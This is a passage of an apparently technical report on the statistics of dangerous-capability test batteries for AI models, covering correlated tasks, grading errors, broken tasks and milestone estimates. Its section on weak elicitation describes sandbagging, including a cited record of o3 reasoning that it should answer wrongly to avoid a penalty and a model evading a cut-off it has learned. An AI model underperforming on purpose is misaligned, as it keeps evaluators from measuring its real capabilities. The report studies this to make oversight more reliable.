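| 13 | 58.4% | 51.4% | 2.1% | 17.8% |

Testers who want the miss rate back near its original 12.8% have to lower the cut-off from 10 to 7, and the rule then flags 59% of safe models. Lowering the cut-off also achieves less than the binomial model suggests. At a cut-off of 7, the rule would miss about one dangerous model in 155 if the tasks were independent, but with this modest correlation it misses about one in eight.

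Ignoring correlation can badly distort estimates of error rates. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven AI models to judge the same answers ten times each and tried to infer the models' error rates from the pattern of verdicts. With a binomial model, which assumes the judgements are independent, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value in none of 42 settings. With a beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation, they contained it about 90% of the time on the balanced benchmark, which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but less often on the harder one. Repeated judgements of one answer are an extreme case, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced benchmark, so the distortion should be smaller for a set of different tasks.

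### More tasks or more families

With independent tasks, testers can make both error rates as small as they like by adding tasks. In this example, keeping both under 5% takes about 67 tasks. With a correlation of 1/6 across the whole battery, no number of tasks can keep both under 5%.

A longer battery gives a better estimate of θ, the model's success rate on tasks of this kind. But under Beta(3,2), 31.25% of dangerous models have a θ below one half, and a rule that requires passing half the tasks will miss nearly all of these if the battery is long enough. With correlated tasks, the miss rate therefore rises slightly towards 31.25%, from 29.5% for 20 tasks to 30.9% for 100 and 31.2% for 1,000. The false alarm rate falls from 36.3% towards the same limit. If the correlation were signal, a low θ would mean that the model really was less capable, and the error rates would not have this limit.

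The effective number of tasks likewise cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 6 in this example, and the original 20 tasks already provide 4.8. In Zhang and Martinez's most correlated case, going from ten judgements to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Adding new task families helps because their tasks share fewer incidental features with the old ones. Suppose the correlation *r* between tasks is 1/6 within a family and zero between families. If each family has *m* tasks, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which depends on the size of the families and not on the total number of tasks. The table compares four ways of building a 100-task battery with a cut-off of 50 passes.

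| Families | Tasks in each | Effective number of tasks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.7 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | about 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.7% |

A battery of 20 tasks from 20 unrelated families has a miss rate of 12.8%, so it misses fewer dangerous models than 100 tasks from five families. Writing a variant of an existing task takes much less work than building a new environment, so testers will be tempted to add variants even though they are less useful. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, generated its questions from a limited set of rules, about 45 per rule, and questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.90. The design effect was about 40, so thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widened the uncertainty from ±1.2 to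 ±7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between questions in widely used benchmarks, so counting every question as independent overstates the evidence.

Testers also need to check that new task families differ from the existing ones, because labels are a poor guide. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the pattern of scores across models to estimate a benchmark's effective dimensionality, or how many independent signals it provides. One benchmark of software tool use lists 20 categories but had an effective dimensionality of 1.5, while a coding benchmark with a single label had 29. A low figure is not necessarily a problem, because the method counts signal and residual correlation together. A battery whose tasks all measured only hacking would also have a low dimensionality, as testers would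 want.

Running the old tasks more often does not substitute for adding new ones either. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) found almost no correlation (about 0.0007) between separate runs at a given problem after accounting for the problem's difficulty. Over a whole benchmark, though, two attempts at the same problem tend to agree because they share its difficulty. Extra attempts can establish that a model solves a particular task 30% of the time, but not how it would do in an environment that the battery leaves out.

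### When correlation reduces errors

Correlation between tasks lowers some error rates in the table of cut-offs. At a cut-off of 13, misses drop from 58.4% to 51.4%, and at a cut-off of 7, false alarms drop from 75.0% to 59.3%. In both cases the model's average score is on the wrong side of the cut-off, so the rule usually misclassifies the model. Correlation makes scores far from the average more common, so more scores land on the right side by luck.

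The same thing happens if the testers misjudged what level of success is dangerous. Suppose a model averaging 0.4 is dangerous, perhaps because an attacker can retry until something works. It passes 8 tasks on average, and the 10-of-20 rule misses it 75.5% of the time if the tasks are independent. With a correlation of 1/6, the miss rate falls to 63.7%.

The advantage of correlated tasks here depends on the testers' mistaken cut-off and disappears once they correct it, so it is no reason to want correlated tasks. At a cut-off of 7, the rule misses the same model 25.0% of the time with independent tasks and 40.7% with correlated ones. Testers still cannot treat the binomial miss rate as a best case, because correlation can move the true rate in either direction.

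### Rules that require one pass or every pass

Correlation changes the error rates most when the cut-off is near either end of the scale. A 1-of-*n* rule flags a model that passes any task, which makes sense when each task simulates a complete attack and a single success would be alarming. Suppose a dangerous model passes each of 20 tasks with probability 0.1. If the tasks are independent, it has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of passing none and not being flagged. With a correlation of 1/6, the beta distribution becomes Beta(0.5, 4.5) and that chance rises to about 42%.

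Correlation affects how to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's failure to complete any of the 13 simulated attacks. A model with a 0.1 probability of completing each attack would fail all 13 about 25% of the time if the outcomes were independent, but about 50% of the time if their correlation were 1/6. The true correlation could be higher or lower, but challenges built together to simulate the same kind of attack are unlikely to be fully independent. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than the binomial calculation suggests.

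Kaur notes that in this kind of model, clustering always raises the chance of seeing no events (here, no passes), because that chance, (1 − θ)ⁿ, falls steeply at first and then levels off as θ rises. AI models with a low θ therefore raise the average chance more than those with a high θ lower it. Kaur also warns against putting the effective number of tasks into the binomial formula. The effective number works well enough for a score near the average. With 4.8 effective tasks, the usual bell-curve approximation puts misses at about 29% for the 10-of-20 rule, close to the correct 29.5%. But it puts the chance of no passes at 0.9 to the power 4.8, or 60%, far from the beta-binomial figure of 42%. The effective number reproduces only the variance, so the beta-binomial model is the safer choice for extreme cut-offs.

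A longer battery reduces the chance of no passes, because the one pass that a 1-of-*n* rule requires is a smaller share of the total. The chance falls slowly, however, and bringing it back down to 12% takes about 284 tasks of the same kind.

Correlation also makes a 1-of-*n* rule less likely to flag a safe model, so it affects both error rates in the same way as using fewer tasks. If a safe model passes each task with probability 0.01, correlation lowers the false alarm rate for 20 tasks from 18% to 8%.

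Under an *n*-of-*n* rule, which flags a model only if it passes every task, correlation makes misses less common and false alarms more common. Testers might use this rule when the tasks are successive steps in an attack, since a single failed step stops it. For a dangerous model that passes each of 20 tasks with probability 0.9, a correlation of 1/6 reduces the miss rate from 88% to 58%. The safe model, with an average success rate of 0.4, has about a 1 in 91 million chance of passing all 20 tasks if they are independent, but about a 1 in 500 chance at the same correlation. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore badly underestimate how often a model completes the whole attack.

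### What the average correlation leaves open

All the results so far for correlated tasks assume that success rates follow a beta distribution. The average correlation determines how spread out the scores are, but not how many fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

A battery of 20 tasks could have an average success rate of 0.6 and a correlation of 1/6 in at least two ways. In the first, every task depends on a tool that one dangerous model in ten cannot operate, and the other nine pass each task with probability 2/3. An elicitation failure that affected every task would look much the same. In the second, one dangerous model in five finds a shortcut that solves every task, and the other four pass each task with probability 1/2. The 10-of-20 rule misses 13.4% of dangerous models in the tool case and 33.0% in the shortcut case.

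A one-factor normal model offers a smoother alternative to the beta. It gives each model a score on each task,

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,M+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i$$

where *M* is common to all the tasks, *E*ᵢ is specific to one, and both follow a standard bell curve. The model passes when *Z*ᵢ exceeds a threshold chosen to give the right average success rate. Hardy and colleagues describe yes-or-no benchmark results with a more general version, in which several abilities can contribute and questions can differ. The correlation ρ between the underlying scores is larger than the correlation between passes. To make passes correlate at 1/6, ρ has to be about 0.26 for a success rate of 0.6 and about 0.37 for a success rate of 0.1.

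| What the tasks share | Misses, 10 of 20 | Misses with endless tasks | Chance of no passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Success rate with a beta distribution | 29.5% | 31.3% | 0.2% |
| One normal factor | 29.4% | 31.1% | 0.2% |
| A tool that one model in ten cannot use | 13.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| A shortcut that one model in five finds | 33.0% | 40.0% | under 0.01% |

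The beta and normal models give nearly the same results in this example and differ only slightly in the tails. For the AI model with a success rate of 0.1, the chance of no passes is 39.7% under the normal model and 41.9% under the beta. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because both assume that success rates vary smoothly from one AI model to the next. A tool that an AI model either can or cannot use produces a very different pattern. It hardly affects the 10-of-20 rule, but under a 1-of-20 rule it leads to about fifty times as many misses as either smooth model predicts.

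Fontana and Semeraro (2021), in *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions*, work out the range of possible distributions for yes-or-no results that are exchangeable. For a battery, exchangeable means that any two patterns with the same number of passes are equally likely. Any distribution over 0 to *n* passes with the right average can meet this condition, because the probability of each count can be split equally among the patterns that produce it.

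Fixing the correlation as well narrows the range, but not by much. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, showed that the extreme cases put all the probability on at most three counts, so a computer can find the exact limits by trying every set of three. They studied bank loans, where a default corresponds to a pass. For 100 loans, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of 1/6 between loans, the number of defaults a bank should expect to stay within 99% of the time could be anything from 2 to 55, while the beta model gave 29.

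Under their formula, the miss rate for the 10-of-20 rule can range from 2% to 69%, with the average success rate still at 0.6 and the correlation at 1/6. At the upper limit, the dangerous model passes 9 tasks 69% of the time and 18 or 19 the rest of the time. At the lower limit, it passes exactly 10 most of the time, sometimes passes all 20, and has a 2% chance of passing none. For the model with a success rate of 0.1, the chance of passing no tasks can range from 0% to 65%.

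Real batteries are unlikely to behave like these extreme cases, and some of the cases are impossible if testers could keep adding tasks of the same kind indefinitely, with the results remaining exchangeable. Under that assumption, a theorem of de Finetti that Fontana and Semeraro discuss implies that each model has some success rate θ, and that its results are independent once θ is fixed. The chance of no passes in the last example must then lie between 17% and 60%. Even the lower limit is above the 12% for independent tasks, so Kaur's point about clustering holds under this assumption.

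A range from 17% to 60% is still too wide for setting a cut-off. To narrow it, testers have to look at what their tasks share. If every task requires the same tool, for example, they can check separately whether the model can use it. If the model fails the battery because it can't use the tool, that failure should not count as evidence that the model is safe.

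## How uncertainty about each task changes the error rates

In the binomial model, a dangerous AI has the same 0.6 chance of passing each task. Real batteries mix easy tasks with hard ones, and testers rarely know an AI's true success rate on any of them. This uncertainty can nearly quadruple the miss rate if the tasks share it, but it makes no difference if it is independent from task to task.

### Differences in difficulty

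Suppose the testers know how hard each task is for the dangerous model in the 10-of-20 example. It passes ten of the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other ten with probability 0.3, so it still passes 12 on average. If the tasks are independent, the pass count follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is a binomial with a separate success rate $p_i$ for each task. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

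where $\bar p$ is the average success rate. Here that comes to 4.8 − 20 × 0.3², or 3.0. The count varies less because an attempt at a 0.9 task or a 0.3 task is more predictable than an attempt at a 0.6 task.

To get the miss rate, a computer can add the tasks one at a time. If $P_j(x)$ is the chance of *x* passes in the first *j* tasks, then

$$P_j(x)=(1-p_j)\,P_{j-1}(x)+p_j\,P_{j-1}(x-1)$$

The 10-of-20 rule misses this model 7.0% of the time, compared with 12.8% when every task has a success rate of 0.6. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 24.5% for a safe model with a success rate of 0.4 on every task to 19.0% for one that passes ten tasks with probability 0.7 and ten with probability 0.1.

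As with correlation, the effect reverses when the model's average is on the wrong side of the cut-off. For a dangerous model that averages 8 passes, the same mix of 0.7 and 0.1 tasks raises the miss rate from 75.5% to 81.0%.

Now suppose the testers don't know which tasks are easy, and each task independently has an even chance of having a pass probability of 0.9 or 0.3. The model's chance of passing any given task is then 0.6, and the tasks are still independent, so the count is binomial again and the miss rate returns to 12.8%. The variance rises by 1.8, back to its binomial value, because the number of easy tasks in the battery now varies by chance.

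The result is very different if the tasks share the same uncertainty. Perhaps they all depend on one tool, and nobody knows whether it suits the model. Every task's success rate is 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.6, but half the time the expected number of passes is only 6.

| Success rates of the dangerous model | Variance of the count | Miss rate, 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
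| 0.6 on every task | 4.8 | 12.8% |
| 0.9 on ten tasks, 0.3 on ten | 3.0 | 7.0% |
| 0.9 or 0.3, separately for each task | 4.8 | 12.8% |
| 0.9 on all tasks or 0.3 on all | 39.0 | 47.6% |

The beta-binomial model is a smoother version of the case in the last row. Testers therefore need to account for uncertainty that the tasks share, but not for uncertainty that is independent from task to task, as long as they have the average right.

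Differences between tasks are also easy to confuse with uncertainty about one task's success rate, which shrinks with more attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. If testers draw *M* tasks at random from a wider class and make *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2+\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}$$

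where ρ is the true success rate on a task and τ² is how much ρ varies across the class. With equal numbers of 0.9 and 0.3 tasks, τ² is 0.09 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.15. At one attempt per task they add up to 0.24, the binomial figure. More attempts reduce only the second term.

Repeated runs can help a rule that averages them only to a limited extent. If the testers drew 20 such tasks and ran each one endlessly, the rule would still miss the dangerous model 5.8% of the time, because 5.8% of batteries contain six or fewer easy tasks. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes independent draws, and that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

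To use the 7.0% figure, testers need success rates for the dangerous model they are worried about. Pass rates from weaker models they have already tested may be a poor guide to these, because a task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, as Milletarì and Kundu also stress. Developers may be tempted to quote the 7.0% figure anyway, since it is the lower one.

### Scoring by repeated attempts

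Many rules credit a task if any one of several attempts succeeds. With a true success rate of *p* and *N* independent attempts, the chance of credit is

$$q=1-(1-p)^N$$

For *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, *q* is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Anthropic's autonomy rule for Claude 3 used this kind of scoring, with a cut-off of three tasks out of five. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% on all five tasks triggers that rule with probability

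$$10q^3(1-q)^2+5q^4(1-q)+q^5=0.77$$

The rule misses a model with a 10% success rate on all five tasks 23% of the time, even though the model needs credit for only three. A model with a 10% success rate on three tasks and no chance on the other two must get credit for all three, which happens 28% of the time.

The number of attempts affects these results as much as the model does. The table compares 10 and 200 attempts per task. Google DeepMind made at most 200 attempts on any of its cyber challenges.

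| True success rate per attempt | Credit for a task, 10 attempts | Flag under 3 of 5, 10 attempts | Credit for a task, 200 attempts | Flag under 3 of 5, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 18.1% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 86.6% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 32.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 76.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 99.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

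A model has an even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts if its success rate per attempt is about 6.7%. With 75 attempts, the success rate needs to be only about 0.9%, and with 200, about 0.35%. A cut-off on the number of tasks solved therefore has no fixed meaning unless the policy also specifies the number of attempts.

Developers can make results comparable by publishing the number of successes as well as whether there were any. If a model succeeds in *c* of *N* attempts, the standard estimate of its chance of at least one success in a smaller number *a* is

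$$1-\binom{N-c}{a}\bigg/\binom{N}{a}$$

Four successes in 200 attempts imply about a 19% chance of credit under a rule that requires at least one success in ten attempts. This chance can't be calculated if the task is recorded only as "solved". Milletarì and Kundu also discuss the opposite rule, which credits a task only if every attempt succeeds. With five attempts, a model with a 0.6 success rate gets credit 99% of the time if it needs one success and 8% of the time if it needs all five.

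All these figures assume that attempts are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* found that separate attempts at one problem are nearly independent once the problem's difficulty is fixed. But attempts usually share a prompt, tools and a practice network, and a different choice of these might have given the model a different success rate. If this sharing creates a correlation of 1/6 between attempts at a task with an average success rate of 10%, the beta-binomial distribution gives a 45% chance of credit after ten attempts instead of 65%. If the tasks remain independent of one another, the 3-of-5 rule then flags the model 41% of the time instead of 77%.

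*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one hidden variable determines whether all attempts succeed or all fail. If the variable is favourable 10% of the time, the model gets credit 10% of the time, whether testers make one attempt or 200. Varying the prompt and tools between attempts guards against this better than repeating one setup.

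Independent attempts can also stop helping well before the model reaches its limit. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with different limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the model used its tokens on independent attempts, it passed 80.0% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 77.8% with 5,000, a difference within the noise. When it could see feedback on its work and revise it, its pass rate rose from 57.8% to 93.3% over the same range. Two hundred independent attempts may therefore reveal less than a few long ones, at least where the model can check its own work.

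### Grading errors

A grader can fail a model that completed the task or pass one that did not. If *m* is the rate of false fails and *f* the rate of false passes, the recorded success rate is

$$p'=p(1-m)+(1-p)f=f+(1-m-f)\,p$$

If grading errors are independent across tasks, the pass count is still binomial, with *p*′ in place of *p*. As the second form of the equation shows, these errors shrink the gap between dangerous and safe models' pass rates to 1 − *m* − *f* times its original size, which makes the two harder to tell apart wherever testers put the cut-off.

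Scoring errors of a realistic size can make the rule miss a dangerous model much more often. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring bug that lowered one model's result on a set of software tasks by 16%, and overly strict numerical tolerances that lowered a model's result on another benchmark by 17%. If each genuine pass in the 10-of-20 example had a 16% chance of being recorded as a failure, the dangerous model's recorded success rate would be 0.504, and the rule would miss it about 40% of the time instead of 12.8%.

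AI graders vary widely in quality. Among the seven that Zhang and Martinez tested, the sum of *m* and *f* on the balanced benchmark ranged from 0.094 for the best grader to 0.908 for the smallest grader, which accepted 79% of wrong answers. With that smallest grader, the dangerous model would have a recorded success rate of 0.84 and the safe one 0.82, and the 10-of-20 rule would flag each more than 99.9% of the time.

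Counting a task as passed if any attempt succeeds makes false passes more likely. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model that cannot do the task has about a 10% chance of passing it in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 200. False fails matter less under this rule because the model gets more chances. Hacking challenges mostly avoid false passes because a program can check whether the model has captured the exact flag, but the problem remains for tasks where the grader must judge quality.

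Adding graders helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. If nine graders each erred independently 10% of the time, their majority verdict would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

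All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Across the datasets, the judges' combined accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would be with independent votes, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The questions were chosen because people disagree on them, so graders of hacking tasks may do better. Still, a developer shouldn't treat agreement among AI graders as proof that *m* and *f* are close to zero.

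The same grader usually marks the whole battery, so its errors may also be correlated across tasks. If the testers don't know whether their grader is strict or lenient, they don't know whether the recorded success rates are all too low or all too high. The formula for *p*′ then gives one binomial for a strict grader and another for a lenient one, and averaging the two gives the pass count the wide spread that shared uncertainty produces.

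Evaluations often have several error-prone stages before the score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes multiplying the share of valid signal that remains after each one. Losses of 30% in making the tasks, 20% in simulating users and 25% in grading leave 42% of the signal. Caban presents this as a heuristic, but it has an exact counterpart for pass-or-fail errors. If each stage flips results independently of the others, the gap between dangerous and safe models' success rates is multiplied by each stage's 1 − *m* − *f*. With the same three losses, a gap of 0.2 would fall to 0.084.

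### Broken tasks and shortcuts

Some errors come from flaws in individual tasks. A broken task, such as one with a missing file or a wrong answer key, may be impossible to pass. If a task has an unintended shortcut, a model that lacks the skill may still pass it. The table shows how three such tasks change the error rates of the 10-of-20 rule when the other 17 work as intended.

| Battery | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
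|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks sound | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Three tasks that no model can pass | 35.9% | 9.2% |
| Three tasks that every model can pass | 3.5% | 55.2% |

Even one broken task raises the miss rate to 18.6%. Once testers know which three tasks are broken, they can drop them and require 9 passes out of the remaining 17, which makes both error rates 19.9%. To recover the original rates, they would have to write new tasks.

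Published benchmarks often contain faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists 88 of 997 questions from GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, as invalid. At that rate, a 20-task battery would contain nearly two bad tasks on average. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top, so faults can hurt a strong model most.

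Truong and colleagues flag questions on which good models do no better than poor ones, then have experts review them. Across nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method needs results from many models, which a developer testing one new model on 20 private tasks may not have.

Tasks for agents, AI systems that act over many steps, may be worse. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. If a battery passed models on 38% of its tasks regardless of skill, the safe model's success rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.63, above the dangerous model's rate on sound tasks.

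The surest way to find such faults is to read the records of what the model did. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this should be a standard part of agent evaluation. They describe agents that found answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and others that copied a bug fix from a later version of the code. They also describe failures that had little to do with ability. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

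Reviewers have reason to examine surprising passes, as Google DeepMind's experts did with Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts. Failures on a dangerous-capability battery deserve at least as much attention, because an unnoticed broken task makes reviewers more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Weak elicitation can lower the success rate on every task at once. If it lowers the dangerous model's rate from 0.6 to 0.5, the 10-of-20 rule misses the model 41% of the time. If the rate falls to 0.4, the rule misses it 75.5% of the time. Adding tasks can raise the miss rate, as it can when tasks are correlated. At a success rate of 0.45, the 10-of-20 rule misses the model 59% of the time, and a 50-of-100 rule misses it about 82% of the time.

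Testers can measure one part of elicitation, the amount of computation they allow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on hacking and other tasks with token budgets of different sizes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also measured the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

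*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares testing a model on a modest token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A failure may show only that the model ran out of tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for the last model may not be adequate for the next. On a healthcare benchmark, though, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

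A small token budget lowers success rates most on the longest tasks, because the model runs out of tokens on those first. In the battery with ten 0.9 tasks and ten 0.3 tasks, suppose the harder ten are also the longest. If the budget makes them impossible and doesn't affect the others, the dangerous model has to pass all ten easy tasks to reach the cut-off. It misses the cut-off 65% of the time, compared with 7% at full budget. AISI's remedy is to keep raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, and to publish scores at several budgets.

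Instructions and the test environment can matter as much as computation. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed an airline customer-service benchmark, using a measure that required success in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate performance by nearly 50%. They also note that adding missing tools often improves scores by more than 10%. Refusals usually count as failures, they write, even though someone who stole a model's weights might be able to remove the training that makes it refuse.

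Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, also affects many tasks together, but the likely size of its effect is much harder to estimate. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models did worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance, so a normal score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't rule out sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a record in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a score would be penalised.

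Those examples show that it can happen, but not how often dangerous models would do it unprompted. If one dangerous model in ten deliberately stayed below the cut-off and the others performed as before, the 10-of-20 rule would miss 21.5% of dangerous models instead of 12.8%. Adjusting the cut-off would not reliably catch a model that had learned where it was set.

Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether people are faking poor results. Someone who knows nothing scores at chance level, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform, and they did not systematically avoid the right answers. The method would be of little use for hacking tasks anyway, since a model that knows nothing about hacking already scores close to zero.

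### Estimating low success rates from milestones

When a model never completes a task, testers may still want to know whether its success rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed estimating this rate from milestones, which are steps the model must complete in order. Testers start the model at each step as if it had finished the earlier ones, measure how often it completes that step, and multiply these rates.

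Suppose a task has three milestones and the model completes each one 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.1%. In 100 complete runs, it has a 90% chance of never succeeding. With 100 runs at each milestone, testers will almost certainly see some successes at all three, and the standard error of their estimate of the overall success rate falls from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.05. This may require little extra testing, since each run covers only part of the task.

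The milestone method assumes there is only one route through the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten multi-step tasks, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. When a run counted as successful only if it hit every milestone in order, the method's 97.5% confidence interval contained the true success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When any run that reached the right final answer counted, the interval contained the true rate for only three. The milestone estimates were consistently too low because models often reached the answer by another path.

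Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the method. They expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex. A programmer with several bugs to fix, for instance, can often start with any of them. Someone hacking a company's network probably has at least as much choice, so a 0.1% estimate for a complete attack is better read as the success rate for one planned route.

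Hidden variables can cause the same kind of error. Suppose a model completes both of a task's milestones when a favourable circumstance is present, which happens 10% of the time, and completes neither otherwise. Testers who measure each milestone in fresh runs will find a 10% success rate for each and multiply the two to get 1%, but the true rate of completing both is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this example to show why measuring average success rates is not enough.

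Google DeepMind uses its second method, expert best-of-N, when the model cannot get past a milestone. At each step the model generates several continuations, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th, the estimated chance of success on that step is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The estimate for the task is the product of the estimates for all its steps.

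This formula never gives a step more than a 50% chance, even if every continuation would have worked, so a task with ten trivial steps gets an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates in their tests bore little relation to the models' actual success rates and were always too low. They concluded that the method is unreliable for safety decisions. Low estimates can cause misses, because a developer who believes them may judge a capable model to be safe.

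A record with no successes at any milestone can still set an upper limit on the risk, but the limit depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. If the success rate at every milestone were about 9%, there would still be a 2.5% chance that all 40 attempts would fail. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row without a failure is only about 0.006%.

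If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, that record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the attacker keeps all progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts, so the first figure greatly understates the danger from such an attacker.

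Both limits assume that the model cannot skip a milestone or find another route, an assumption that failed in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. They also assume that no state the attacker reaches in practice offers a better chance of success than the states the testers prepared. The failed attempts provide no evidence about either assumption.

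## Estimating the correlation from evaluation data

Examiners can measure how correlated tasks are much more easily than AI testers can. Thousands of people may sit the same licensing exam, so an examiner can check whether candidates who do surprisingly well on one question also do surprisingly well on another. A dangerous-capability battery may have results from only a dozen models, several of them successive versions from one developer, and none of the others may be as strong as the model under test.

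### What one model's results leave open

Let $P_{ji}$ be the chance that model *j* passes task *i*, which belongs to family *f*. A simple way to write down what affects that chance is

$$\log\frac{P_{ji}}{1-P_{ji}}=C_j+U_j+V_{jf}-D_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of a pass, which is zero at even odds and rises with the chance of success. $C_j$ is the model's capability and $D_i$ is the task's difficulty. Residual correlation comes from the other two terms, which are unrelated to the capability. $U_j$ helps or hurts the model on the whole battery, and $V_{jf}$ does so within one family.

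Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 hacking tasks. It might succeed at 60% of hacking tasks in general, or it might succeed at only 50% but be well suited to the command-line tool that all 20 tasks use. Because $C_j$ and $U_j$ appear only as a sum, no analysis of these results can distinguish between the two explanations. More attempts would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate its two terms.

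Results from other models aren't enough by themselves to estimate how large $U_j$ tends to be. The spread of scores among 30 models that were equally good at hacking would show this, but testers would need some other measure of hacking ability to know that the models were equally good.

Luck within families is easier to detect, but measuring it well still takes many models. When two tasks are unrelated, their observed correlation across *N* models typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.32 for 10 models and 0.20 for 26. With 26 models and 20 unrelated tasks, roughly 30 of the 190 pairs would show a correlation above 0.20 by chance.

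Running the same models again does not solve the shortage. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add independent respondents. Related models are also a problem, because the usual standard errors for task difficulty treat each model as independent.

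### Standard errors clustered by family

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation. The method needs only one model's results and a list of which tasks belong to which family.

Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and subtract the average score from every result. Then add up these deviations within each family, square each family's total, add the squares and divide by $n^2$. Leaving aside a small-sample adjustment, this gives

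$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{f}\Big(\sum_{i\in f}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the result on task *i* and $\bar s$ is the average. If the tasks in a family are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel before the squaring. If they pass and fail together, the deviations pile up.

The following invented data describe one model that passes 12 of 20 tasks, arranged in five families of four.

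| Family | Passes out of 4 | Sum of deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
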